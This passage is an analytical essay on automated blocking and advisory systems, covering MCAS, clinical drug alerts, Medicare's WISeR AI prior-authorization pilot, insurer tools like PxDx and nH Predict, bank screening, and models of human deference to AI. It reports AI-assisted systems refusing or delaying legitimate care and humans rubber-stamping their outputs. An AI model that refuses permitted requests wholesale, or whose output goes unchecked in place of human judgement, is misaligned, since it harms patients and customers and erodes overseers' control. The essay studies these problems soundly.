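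MCAS was originally designed to act only when the angle between wing and airflow was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removing the g-force condition and raising the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot corrected it. Boeing did not fully revise the safety assessment it had given the FAA, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. When passenger flights began, many of the people who oversaw MCAS or were affected by it were still relying on the description of the earlier, considerably weaker version.

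MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A faulty reading also led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Auto GCAS does nothing when it cannot verify its sensors. When it does act, it makes one manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The original MCAS acted on an unchecked sensor reading and kept acting against the pilot. Boeing's redesign moved it much closer to the Auto GCAS pattern. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, since a disagreement reveals a fault but not which sensor is right. It also activates only once per high-angle event, and the pilot can always overpower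 it with the control column.

### Prescribing alerts and why doctors dismiss them

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results. If it finds a problem, it usually shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of them, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Override rates can be higher when all medication alerts are counted. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports an override rate of 98 percent for 850,672 alerts in 2023.

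Many of these overrides are correct, because real danger is rare. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 99 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. The check will flag about ten safe orders for every dangerous one, so only 9 percent of its alerts will be right. If three such checks made independent mistakes and two had to agree, 77 percent of alerts would be right. Hospitals can't easily copy this arrangement from industry, because three checks that read the same patient record would all be affected by any error in it.

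Clinicians also override alerts that are right. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode nearly 96 percent, and reviewers who read the charts judged 45.4 percent of those overrides appropriate. For the most serious interactions, clinicians overrode 87 percent of alerts, and the reviewers judged almost none of those overrides appropriate. Drugs harmed about five patients for every 100 overrides.

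It is unclear whether soft alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harms they targeted. With so few studies, a real benefit could have gone undetected.

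A prescription review system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai has three levels of block. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many flagged prescriptions the system stopped in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
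| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The levels cover different mistakes, so the strength of the block does not explain the whole difference. The warning level was also weaker than it looks. If a pharmacist was online, the doctor's reason went to the pharmacist for review, but the prescription passed if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, which happened in about a fifth of these reviews. A doctor could also override a pharmacist's refusal by writing another reason.

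The people who wrote the rules had more influence than those who reviewed individual cases. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children aged 3 to 11. The system had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, it stopped 85 percent of the spray prescriptions it flagged. The revised rule altered thousands of prescriptions, although the software's role stayed the same.

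### A trial of a harder stop

If doctors ignore soft alerts, the obvious remedy is to make the alerts harder to dismiss. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of this idea that they and their colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes warfarin much more likely to cause bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to a new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

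The new alert was a nearly hard stop. It blocked the order and displayed instructions to cancel the other drug or call the pharmacy. Clinicians could override it on screen only by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, and they did so for just seven alerts.

After 57.2 percent of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 percent of 148 cases in the comparison group. The alert's effect weakened after the first three months, though the groups still differed at the end.

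The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it. Two did not get the antibiotic when they needed it, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says that none of the four came to harm and that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical because it was certain the alert would work and thought it would be wrong to withhold it from half the clinicians.

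The trial did not measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. It does show that a block can change orders very effectively and still be a bad idea if the designers have not worked out what happens to a patient who needs the drug. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, who can ask about the patient before they object.

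A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested a milder alert about combining warfarin with common painkillers, which can also cause bleeding. Half of 1,963 clinicians got an alert they had to answer, and the rest got a standard alert that required no answer. Clinicians made the desired choice after 25 percent of the new alerts and 28 percent of the standard ones, so requiring an answer brought no benefit. The two trials involved different drugs and different comparison groups, but together they suggest that taking away clinicians' power to lift a block themselves matters far more than requiring an extra click.

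### Ways around a hard stop

Later evidence also favors hard stops, but only tentatively. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review of 32 articles conducted by Yale researchers. Four of the studies compared hard and soft stops directly, and hard stops worked better in three. None of the four compared how often the two kinds led to patient harm, the question raised by the Philadelphia trial.

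Some clinicians in the reviewed studies worked around the stops. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, and doctors stopped using the template. In another study, staff appeared to enter false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. False data may do more damage than an open override, which at least leaves an accurate record for the next doctor. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication safety bulletin, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in designing hard stops to reduce workarounds.

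Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have soft limits that staff can override and hard limits that they cannot. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9 percent of the alerts for soft limits. They could get around a hard limit by leaving the safety software and programming the pump manually in its basic mode. About 4 percent of infusions (542,051) ran in that mode. The data do not show how many of these followed a hard stop, and some may have been for drugs not in the software's library.

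Souza and colleagues, who work for the medical equipment company Baxter, report that hard limits accounted for 68 percent of "good catches", meaning alerts that led staff to change the settings. This figure overstates the benefit of hard limits, because the study counted any attempt to exceed one as a good catch by definition. If a nurse had a good reason to give an unusual dose, and then gave up or found another way to deliver it, the study would still have counted a good catch.

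### Learned filters

Hospitals have begun to use machine learning to reduce false alerts. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, a commercial system, to flag likely prescription errors. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. At two medical centers in Boston, 68.2 percent of MedAware's alerts concerned problems that the existing software would not have flagged, and reviewers judged about 80 percent of a sample clinically valid. If these results hold up elsewhere, such systems would be a large improvement, because doctors would have a reason to read alerts again.

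Other systems keep the old rules and learn which alerts to hide. Such a filter can veto the blocker, and its mistakes are harder to notice than a false alert because the doctor never learns that a warning existed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes filters that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts, and says that single-site studies have shown them to be feasible. But the clinicians whom Edrees and colleagues studied dismissed most alerts about the most serious drug interactions, nearly always wrongly. A filter trained to predict those dismissals would learn to hide the most important warnings. Training on reviewers' judgements or on harm to patients would avoid this, but such data are scarce and expensive.

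Some hospital alerts already do more than block. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the drug from the order by default and offers naproxen as a replacement. Naming one alternative makes the alert easy to follow, but it also influences which drug the patient gets, so the alert is closer to proposing than to blocking.

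A filter has more lasting power if it can edit the patient's record. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) discusses software that could suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after the patient has taken a related antibiotic without trouble. This could help many patients, because most people with a recorded penicillin allergy are not allergic when tested. But changing the allergy field affects every later check that reads it, including hard stops that nobody has altered, whereas hiding an alert affects only one order.

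## Do compliance screens become the real decision-maker?

Doctors can dismiss most alerts on a hospital computer but not an insurer's refusal to pay. American insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a service to be assured of payment. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities, for years rarely required it. In 2023 the requirement applied to less than 1 percent of spending under Part B, which covers doctors' and outpatient services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

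In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired private companies to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and encouraged them to use AI. The pilot is unusually well documented for a machine-learning system that can block requests, because a lawsuit has forced the release of contracts, letters and internal reports.

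### How a request moves through WISeR

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, describes the procedure. The doctor or hospital can send a request, with the patient's records, to the company that covers the state, either directly or through Medicare's regional claims processor. Or they can skip the request, treat the patient and submit a claim, which the company then reviews before payment. Before WISeR, less than 1 percent of claims went through a manual review of that kind.

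The company checks whether the records show that the treatment meets Medicare's existing coverage rules, and may use software to do much of the reading. A licensed clinician must make the final decision on any refusal, but not on approvals, so a company could let software approve requests without human review.

If the company approves, the claims processor will generally pay. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and ask to discuss the case with a reviewer. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, but the claims processor will then deny the claim. The ordinary appeals process opens only after that denial, so someone has to provide the treatment without expecting payment before anyone can appeal. Few clinics are likely to do that with an expensive implant.

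Doctors therefore still propose treatment, and a refusal blocks payment for it but doesn't prohibit it. The patient may bear much of the burden of a resubmission. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every few months. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first, so he had to make the journey again. The clinic then asked for a third visit to record how he felt, and he didn't go.

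### Paying the blocker from what it blocks

CMS pays Medicare's regular claims processors for the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent, which it calculates from requests that "did not result in a paid claim". A company earns nothing from a refusal that is reversed on appeal, and presumably nothing if the doctor resubmits the request, gets approval and is paid. It earns money from refusals that doctors and patients accept, whether or not those refusals were correct.

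In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed only about 12 percent of refusals in 2023, according to Center for Medicare Advocacy figures quoted in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. If a WISeR company wrongly refused 100 requests, nobody resubmitted them, and 12 were successfully appealed, the company would still keep its payment for the other 88. The real number of uncorrected refusals is probably lower because resubmission is free and unlimited in WISeR, but it depends on how many times a busy clinic will resubmit.

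CMS also cuts a company's pay for poor scores on the speed and accuracy of its decisions. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the cut is only 5 to 10 percent. A company that lost 10 percent could recover the money by averting about 11 percent more spending.

These figures show an incentive but don't show that any company acted on it. The incentive still matters for whether the role stays narrow. A stock exchange loses trading fees during a halt and a power plant loses output after a trip, so both have more reason than a WISeR company to avoid unnecessary stops.

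### What the GAO decided

Four senators asked the GAO whether CMS should have sent its July 2025 notice announcing WISeR to Congress before the pilot began. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance and changed nothing about what Medicare covers. On May 12, 2026, the GAO decided that the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress.

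The GAO reasoned in part that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional claims processors to the WISeR companies. The processors still formally approve or deny each claim, but the companies' decisions bind them. The GAO relied on a 1982 court case about home health agencies that had been able to send their claims directly to the government. The court held that making them use contractors instead substantially affected their rights. The GAO added that the companies' technology and the way CMS pays them could change which claims succeed, even under the same coverage rules.

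Formal and real authority have separated here, as the GAO, the government's own auditor, has said. But the authority moved from one group of companies to another, and the GAO did not find that it had moved to software. The GAO also said that the pilot's eventual effect on coverage was unclear, because it had to judge what the notice could do before the notice took effect.

How often clinicians reject a recommendation to refuse determines whether they or the software make the decisions at each company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that sued for the records, still described the companies' AI systems as largely unknown after publishing about 1,000 pages of them. A required signature shows who is responsible for a refusal, but experiments on deference give reason to doubt that the signer always makes a second judgement.

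### The first three months

EFF published the first records in September 2026. On October 27, it released more than 800 further pages, announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). These include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Hanson describes the letters in the *Newsweek* article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

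| Date in 2026 | Company and state | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three |
| February 20 | Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal was still not working by an extended deadline |
| February 27 | Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| March 17 | Virtix Health, Washington | Letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of refusals raised questions |

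Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in total in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Private insurers refuse a much smaller share. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that they denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three insurance markets. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports rates of 2 to 25 percent for individual insurers. Virtix's rate was at least twice the highest of those. The comparison is rough, because CMS chose services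 that it considers prone to waste, and some refusals may have been for missing paperwork that doctors later supplied.

A blocker can cause harm without refusing anything, simply by delaying treatment, as happened in Ohio. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was ready. Yet in March, Ohio doctors complained of waiting weeks for answers. One had a case that waited more than a month and a half, and another described three patients crying in pain while they waited for approval of a spinal procedure.

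The fullest account of delays comes from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Patients used to complete procedures in about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight. The office of Sen. Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results. Hospitals lose income when procedures are delayed, and the sample is small, but CMS described the same kind of trouble in its own letters. The letters do not establish that any patient permanently lost needed care. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

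### How much treatment fell

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota, Michael Barnett of Brown University and their colleagues published the first estimate of the pilot's effect in *JAMA* in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the study. The researchers used a database of health records covering more than 300 million patients to compare monthly use of the targeted services in the six states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after.

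| Change against the trend in other states | January–March | April–June | All six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −21% | −18% | about −20% |

They also found no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but then left out, which makes it much more likely that the pilot caused the fall than some other change in the six states. CMS also cut what it pays for skin substitutes, which are among the targeted products, on the day WISeR began, but that does not explain the fall because the new price applied in every state.

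The study counts treatments rather than requests, so its count reflects cases where a doctor stops offering an injection to avoid the paperwork. A refusal rate misses these cases because there is no request to refuse. The fall in treatments combines them with refusals and with treatments that were only given late.

Delays may explain some of the fading effect. If patients had their postponed winter injections in the spring, the first quarter would look worse and the second better, even if nobody's behaviour changed. The University of Minnesota suggests two other causes: the companies sorted out their early problems, and doctors learned to meet the requirements. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly and that there may be "relatively little change in who gets care". In that case the pilot would end up much like a blocker that refuses at random, which changes almost nothing after enough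 resubmissions. The other services had recovered much less by June, so this may be true only of injections.

Nobody yet knows how much of the lost care was useful, which Neprash calls the key question the study cannot answer in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). A 2022 review by a federal inspector general found that 13 percent of the requests Medicare Advantage insurers refused had met Medicare's rules. If WISeR's refusals were about as accurate, most would be correct under the rules, but 20,000 refusals would include about 2,600 wrong ones. This estimate leaves out patients whose doctors never requested approval.

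### The case for the pilot

CMS has good reasons to check these services. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and it chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or of little value to patients. An unnecessary spinal implant can also hurt the patient, and the USC Schaeffer Center lists steering patients away from unneeded treatment as a possible benefit of the pilot. According to RISE's *New report*, the pilot excludes services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

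CMS also says that it has not changed any coverage rule. Doctors already had to keep the records that WISeR asks for, and an early check can tell them before they do the work that Medicare won't pay for it. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the agency expected results to vary at first and approvals to rise with experience, and it attributes some delays to portals and billing rather than AI. The fading effect in the *JAMA* study fits that account, as do the complaints in CMS's letters, which are mostly about missing letters and broken websites. CMS's letters also show that it was checking on its contractors within weeks, which many private insurers' customers can't count on.

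This defence answers the complaints about the launch better than those about the payment system, which will still reward refusals even once every portal works. The skin substitutes also show that a flat price can save money without a veto or any review of individual patients. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that the new price, $127.14 per square centimetre, should cut spending on them by 90 percent and save nearly $20 billion a year.

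The pilot could grow. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS lists candidates for later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, and acknowledges that some of these reviews would be urgent. Extending WISeR to these services would make it harder to claim that it leaves out care that cannot wait. But CMS has also considered exempting doctors with good records, which would reduce the companies' role.

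Opponents in Congress have tried twice to stop the pilot. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). As of early December, WISeR is still running under a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, and the next spending bill gives opponents another chance.

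### Cigna's batches and nH Predict's dates

Private insurers have used automated review for longer. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have increased and led to class actions and congressional investigations. The two best-known cases concern Cigna and UnitedHealth.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on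 each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because the reviews happened after treatment. The last point is fair, although a patient could still be billed. If ProPublica's account is right, a fixed list made the decisions and the doctors' signatures were a formality, so a required human signature can lose its meaning even without a learned model.

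A class action over PxDx is before a federal court in California. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge rejected Cigna's argument that PxDx reviews satisfied that promise and let part of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

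The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It predicts how many days a patient leaving hospital will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, based on a comparison with past patients. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, down from an earlier target of 3 percent. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. Even as an average over many patients, such a target would leave staff little room to disagree with the prediction.

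A tool used in this way does more than block, because if the insurer stops paying on the date the tool supplies, the software has in effect chosen the length of the stay. The default is also worse for the patient than with an ordinary refusal, because care already under way ends unless someone pays for it privately.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan for a patient's needs, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria. The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two claims for breach of contract to proceed because the company's documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.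 He did not decide whether the company had broken that promise.

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. That number is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so the number is very weak evidence about the refusals that weren't appealed. The reversal rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate across all refusals. In Medicare Advantage as a whole, appeals overturned more than 80 percent of contested refusals, while the inspector general's review found that 13 percent of refused requests had met the rules.

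The evidence on UnitedHealth's overall behaviour is better. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the company refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews over the same period. This doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase, because other policies changed too.

### A million payments and ten bad ones

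Banks screen far more transactions than insurers do, and almost all of those transactions are harmless. Suppose a bank processes one million payments, ten of which are prohibited. Its sanctions screen catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The staff then receive about 10,000 false alerts along with the ten correct ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

The table shows what happens if the screen becomes more precise, assuming that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert.

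| Share of good payments flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Chance that an alert is right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.08% | 800 | 10 | 1.2% | 135 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 18 hours |

Reviewing the alerts in the first row takes one employee about a year. A reviewer who released every payment without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would let through all ten that should be blocked, so banks cannot judge reviewers by how often they are right. Some banks test reviewers by adding fake violations to the queue.

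The second row corresponds to the 92 percent cut in false alarms that Allen and Hatfield measured with language models. That cut would save the bank most of the cost, but 80 out of 81 alerts would still be false. Better software can't remove the problem while true violations are this rare.

A sanctions screen holds a payment before it leaves, but most anti-money-laundering software looks for suspicious patterns in transactions that have already gone through, such as many cash deposits just under a reporting limit. If a reviewer at a US bank finds an alert convincing, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury. The software doesn't stop any transactions by itself, so its role is advisory.

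The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and a report can help investigators even if they never contact the bank, but the survey still shows that banks put a lot of work into alerts that lead nowhere.

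### From alerts to closed accounts

A bank can also reduce its alerts by getting rid of the customers who cause them. Let r be what the bank earns from a customer in a year, n the number of alerts the customer causes, c the cost of reviewing one, q the chance that the bank misses a real crime by the customer, and L what that would cost in fines and other losses. The customer is worth keeping only if

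r > nc + qL.

Suppose a small shop that sends money abroad for migrant workers earns the bank $150 a year and causes five alerts, each costing $40 to review. Reviewing the alerts costs $200, so the bank loses $50 a year on the account even if every alert is false and q is zero. The bank may not know in advance which shops will cause alerts, but it knows that shops of this kind often do. Closing all their accounts, which bankers call de-risking, is cheaper than examining them one at a time.

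This gives a screen with little power over payments much more power over customers. The screen could only delay a payment for review, and the reviewers may have released every one. Closing the account stops all the customer's later payments through that bank, and the customer can no longer resubmit them. Customers often cannot find out why, because US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. People at the bank decide to close the account, and the screen influences that decision only through the work it creates, so no record of blocked payments would show its influence.

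The clearest evidence comes from a 2018 GAO study, which estimated that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. A similar share limited or refused accounts for some kinds of customer, partly because those customers brought closer scrutiny. Some closures were surely right, since smugglers do launder money there, but the GAO could not determine how many.

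Banks do the same to one another. A correspondent bank handles payments for a bank in another country, and a small country may depend on a few of them for its trade. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. The fall was steeper in countries with weaker controls on financial crime. The cost of compliance explains only part of the fall, because low profits and mergers also contributed.

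In Britain, banks closed about 343,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The issue became political in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. The FCA then asked banks for their reasons, and none reported closing accounts mainly because of a customer's political views. The reasons they gave most often were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. The FCA relied on what the banks said about their own motives, which is a serious weakness.

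The British and American governments have both responded. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, British banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why in enough detail for them to understand. The rule has exceptions for suspected serious crime, so it helps customers whom a screen has flagged least. In the United States, President Trump ordered regulators in August 2025 to stop treating a customer's effect on a bank's reputation as a risk. The OCC, which regulates national banks, reported in December 2025 that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to certain lawful industries, such as oil and firearms, between 2020 and 2023. Those restrictions came mostly from written policies about reputation and values, so they are little evidence of how screening works, and ending them would leave the inequality above unchanged.

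### What learned screens change

A learned screen can change the inequality by reducing n. If the money-transfer shop caused 92 percent fewer alerts, the number would fall from five a year to 0.4, and the cost of reviewing them would fall from $200 to $16. The bank would then earn $134 from the account instead of losing $50.

When Google launched a machine-learning system for detecting money laundering in 2023, it said the system had cut HSBC's alerts by more than 60 percent while finding two to four times as much suspicious activity. Google was selling the system, but its figures point in the same direction as Allen and Hatfield's test of sanctions screening.

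The harder problem is that such a system learns mainly from past analysts' decisions about whom to report. A bank rarely finds out whether a customer it reported was a criminal, because the police seldom reply. If those analysts were quicker to suspect money-transfer shops, the model may learn to do the same, and alerts would fall less for those shops than for other customers. A bank can check for this by counting alerts and confirmed cases separately for each kind of customer.

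Past closures make the gap in the data worse. A bank that closed all its money-transfer accounts years ago has no recent payments for training a model to recognize an honest shop, so the first shops to return would probably cause many alerts again. To correct this, the bank would have to accept some of these shops at a loss for a while.

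## Why do people defer to a system that was meant to advise?

On paper, the bank staff who review alerts and the clinicians who sign Medicare refusals have the final say, but they may just follow the software. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) described a similar gap between managers and their staff. They distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions), and argued that a manager who has formal authority but lacks time or information will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends.

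### A manager with too little time

In their model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who has the right to choose. The principal can study the projects too, but this takes effort. If she learns enough to compare them, she picks the one she likes best. If she doesn't, she knows only that the better-informed subordinate favours this one. Some of the others would be disastrous, so she does better to approve the recommendation than to pick blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the principal could overrule every recommendation.

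How carefully she checks depends on what she stands to gain. Suppose her best project is worth B, the subordinate has a recommendation with probability e, and the recommended project is also her own favourite with probability α. (If it is not, it is worth nothing to her.) A successful check then raises her expected payoff by (1 − αe)B. If she supervises m subordinates and checks each one's proposal successfully with probability E, she adds attention until

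(1 − αe)B = g′(mE).

Here g′ is the cost of a little more attention, which rises with the total she is already paying.

If software replaces the subordinates and recommends something in every case, e is 1. The left side then no longer depends on the number of cases, so the reviewer's total attention doesn't either. A reviewer who makes 20 full checks a day will make 20 whether 40 cases arrive or 200. The table compares software that is right 90 percent of the time with software that is right 95 percent, assuming g′ rises in proportion to total attention.

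| Cases a day | Share checked (90% right) | Mistakes followed | Share checked (95% right) | Mistakes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 8 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 10% | 18 | 5% | 9.5 |

At 200 cases a day, the reviewer checks only 20, so the less accurate software has real authority over nine cases in ten, although nobody has changed the rules. The more accurate software halves the value of a check, so the reviewer makes only 10 a day. Fewer mistakes get through at most workloads, but more get through at 20 cases a day, because the reviewer checked all 20 when the software was less accurate.

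Deadlines work in a similar way. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a project loses its value, the less time the principal spends checking it. A subordinate with a self-serving project may therefore submit it late, though lateness can also arouse suspicion. Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because each one has to do the full work of checking for only part of the benefit.

An uninformed principal does not always have to approve what a subordinate recommends. If some recommendations could do real harm, she can refuse all of them until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules the harm out. She can therefore use a veto to obtain reasons, but only if she can verify the evidence.

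A busy manager loses some control over human subordinates, but they put more work into their ideas when they expect them to go through. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run firm always gives its managers more people than they can comfortably supervise. Software doesn't work harder when its reviewer is busy, so a firm that overloads the reviewer loses control without gaining any effort.

### When the adviser is an AI system

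Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to AI. In their version, the AI finds the employer's best option with some probability, and a person who can also look for a good option decides how hard to try. The better the AI, the less the person gains by looking, and Athey, Bryan and Gans ask whether people might "fall asleep at the wheel".

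A numerical example shows how an AI could make decisions less accurate by leading a person to try less hard. Suppose the person and the employer want the same thing, the AI finds the right option with probability E, and effort e lowers the person's payoff by e²/2. The person then chooses e = 1 − E, and together they find the right option with probability E + (1 − E)². A person working alone always finds it. With an AI that finds it half the time, the person tries half as hard and the pair succeed 75 percent of the time. Even with an AI that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the pair succeed only 91 percent of the time.

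Real losses are likely to be smaller, because people working alone are rarely right every time and may not reduce their effort so readily. The person also saves effort, which the employer's result does not include. If effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, a better AI always improves the result.

In this model, the formal right to decide matters when the AI's choice differs from the person's. Suppose the option the AI finds is worth half as much to the person as their own favourite, and the AI finds it 80 percent of the time. The person's effort is then 0.6 with the final say and 0.2 without it. So people who keep the right to decide put in more effort, even if they seldom depart from the AI's choice. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes do better by choosing an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or one whose recommendations the staff dislike.

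### Trust, effort and blame

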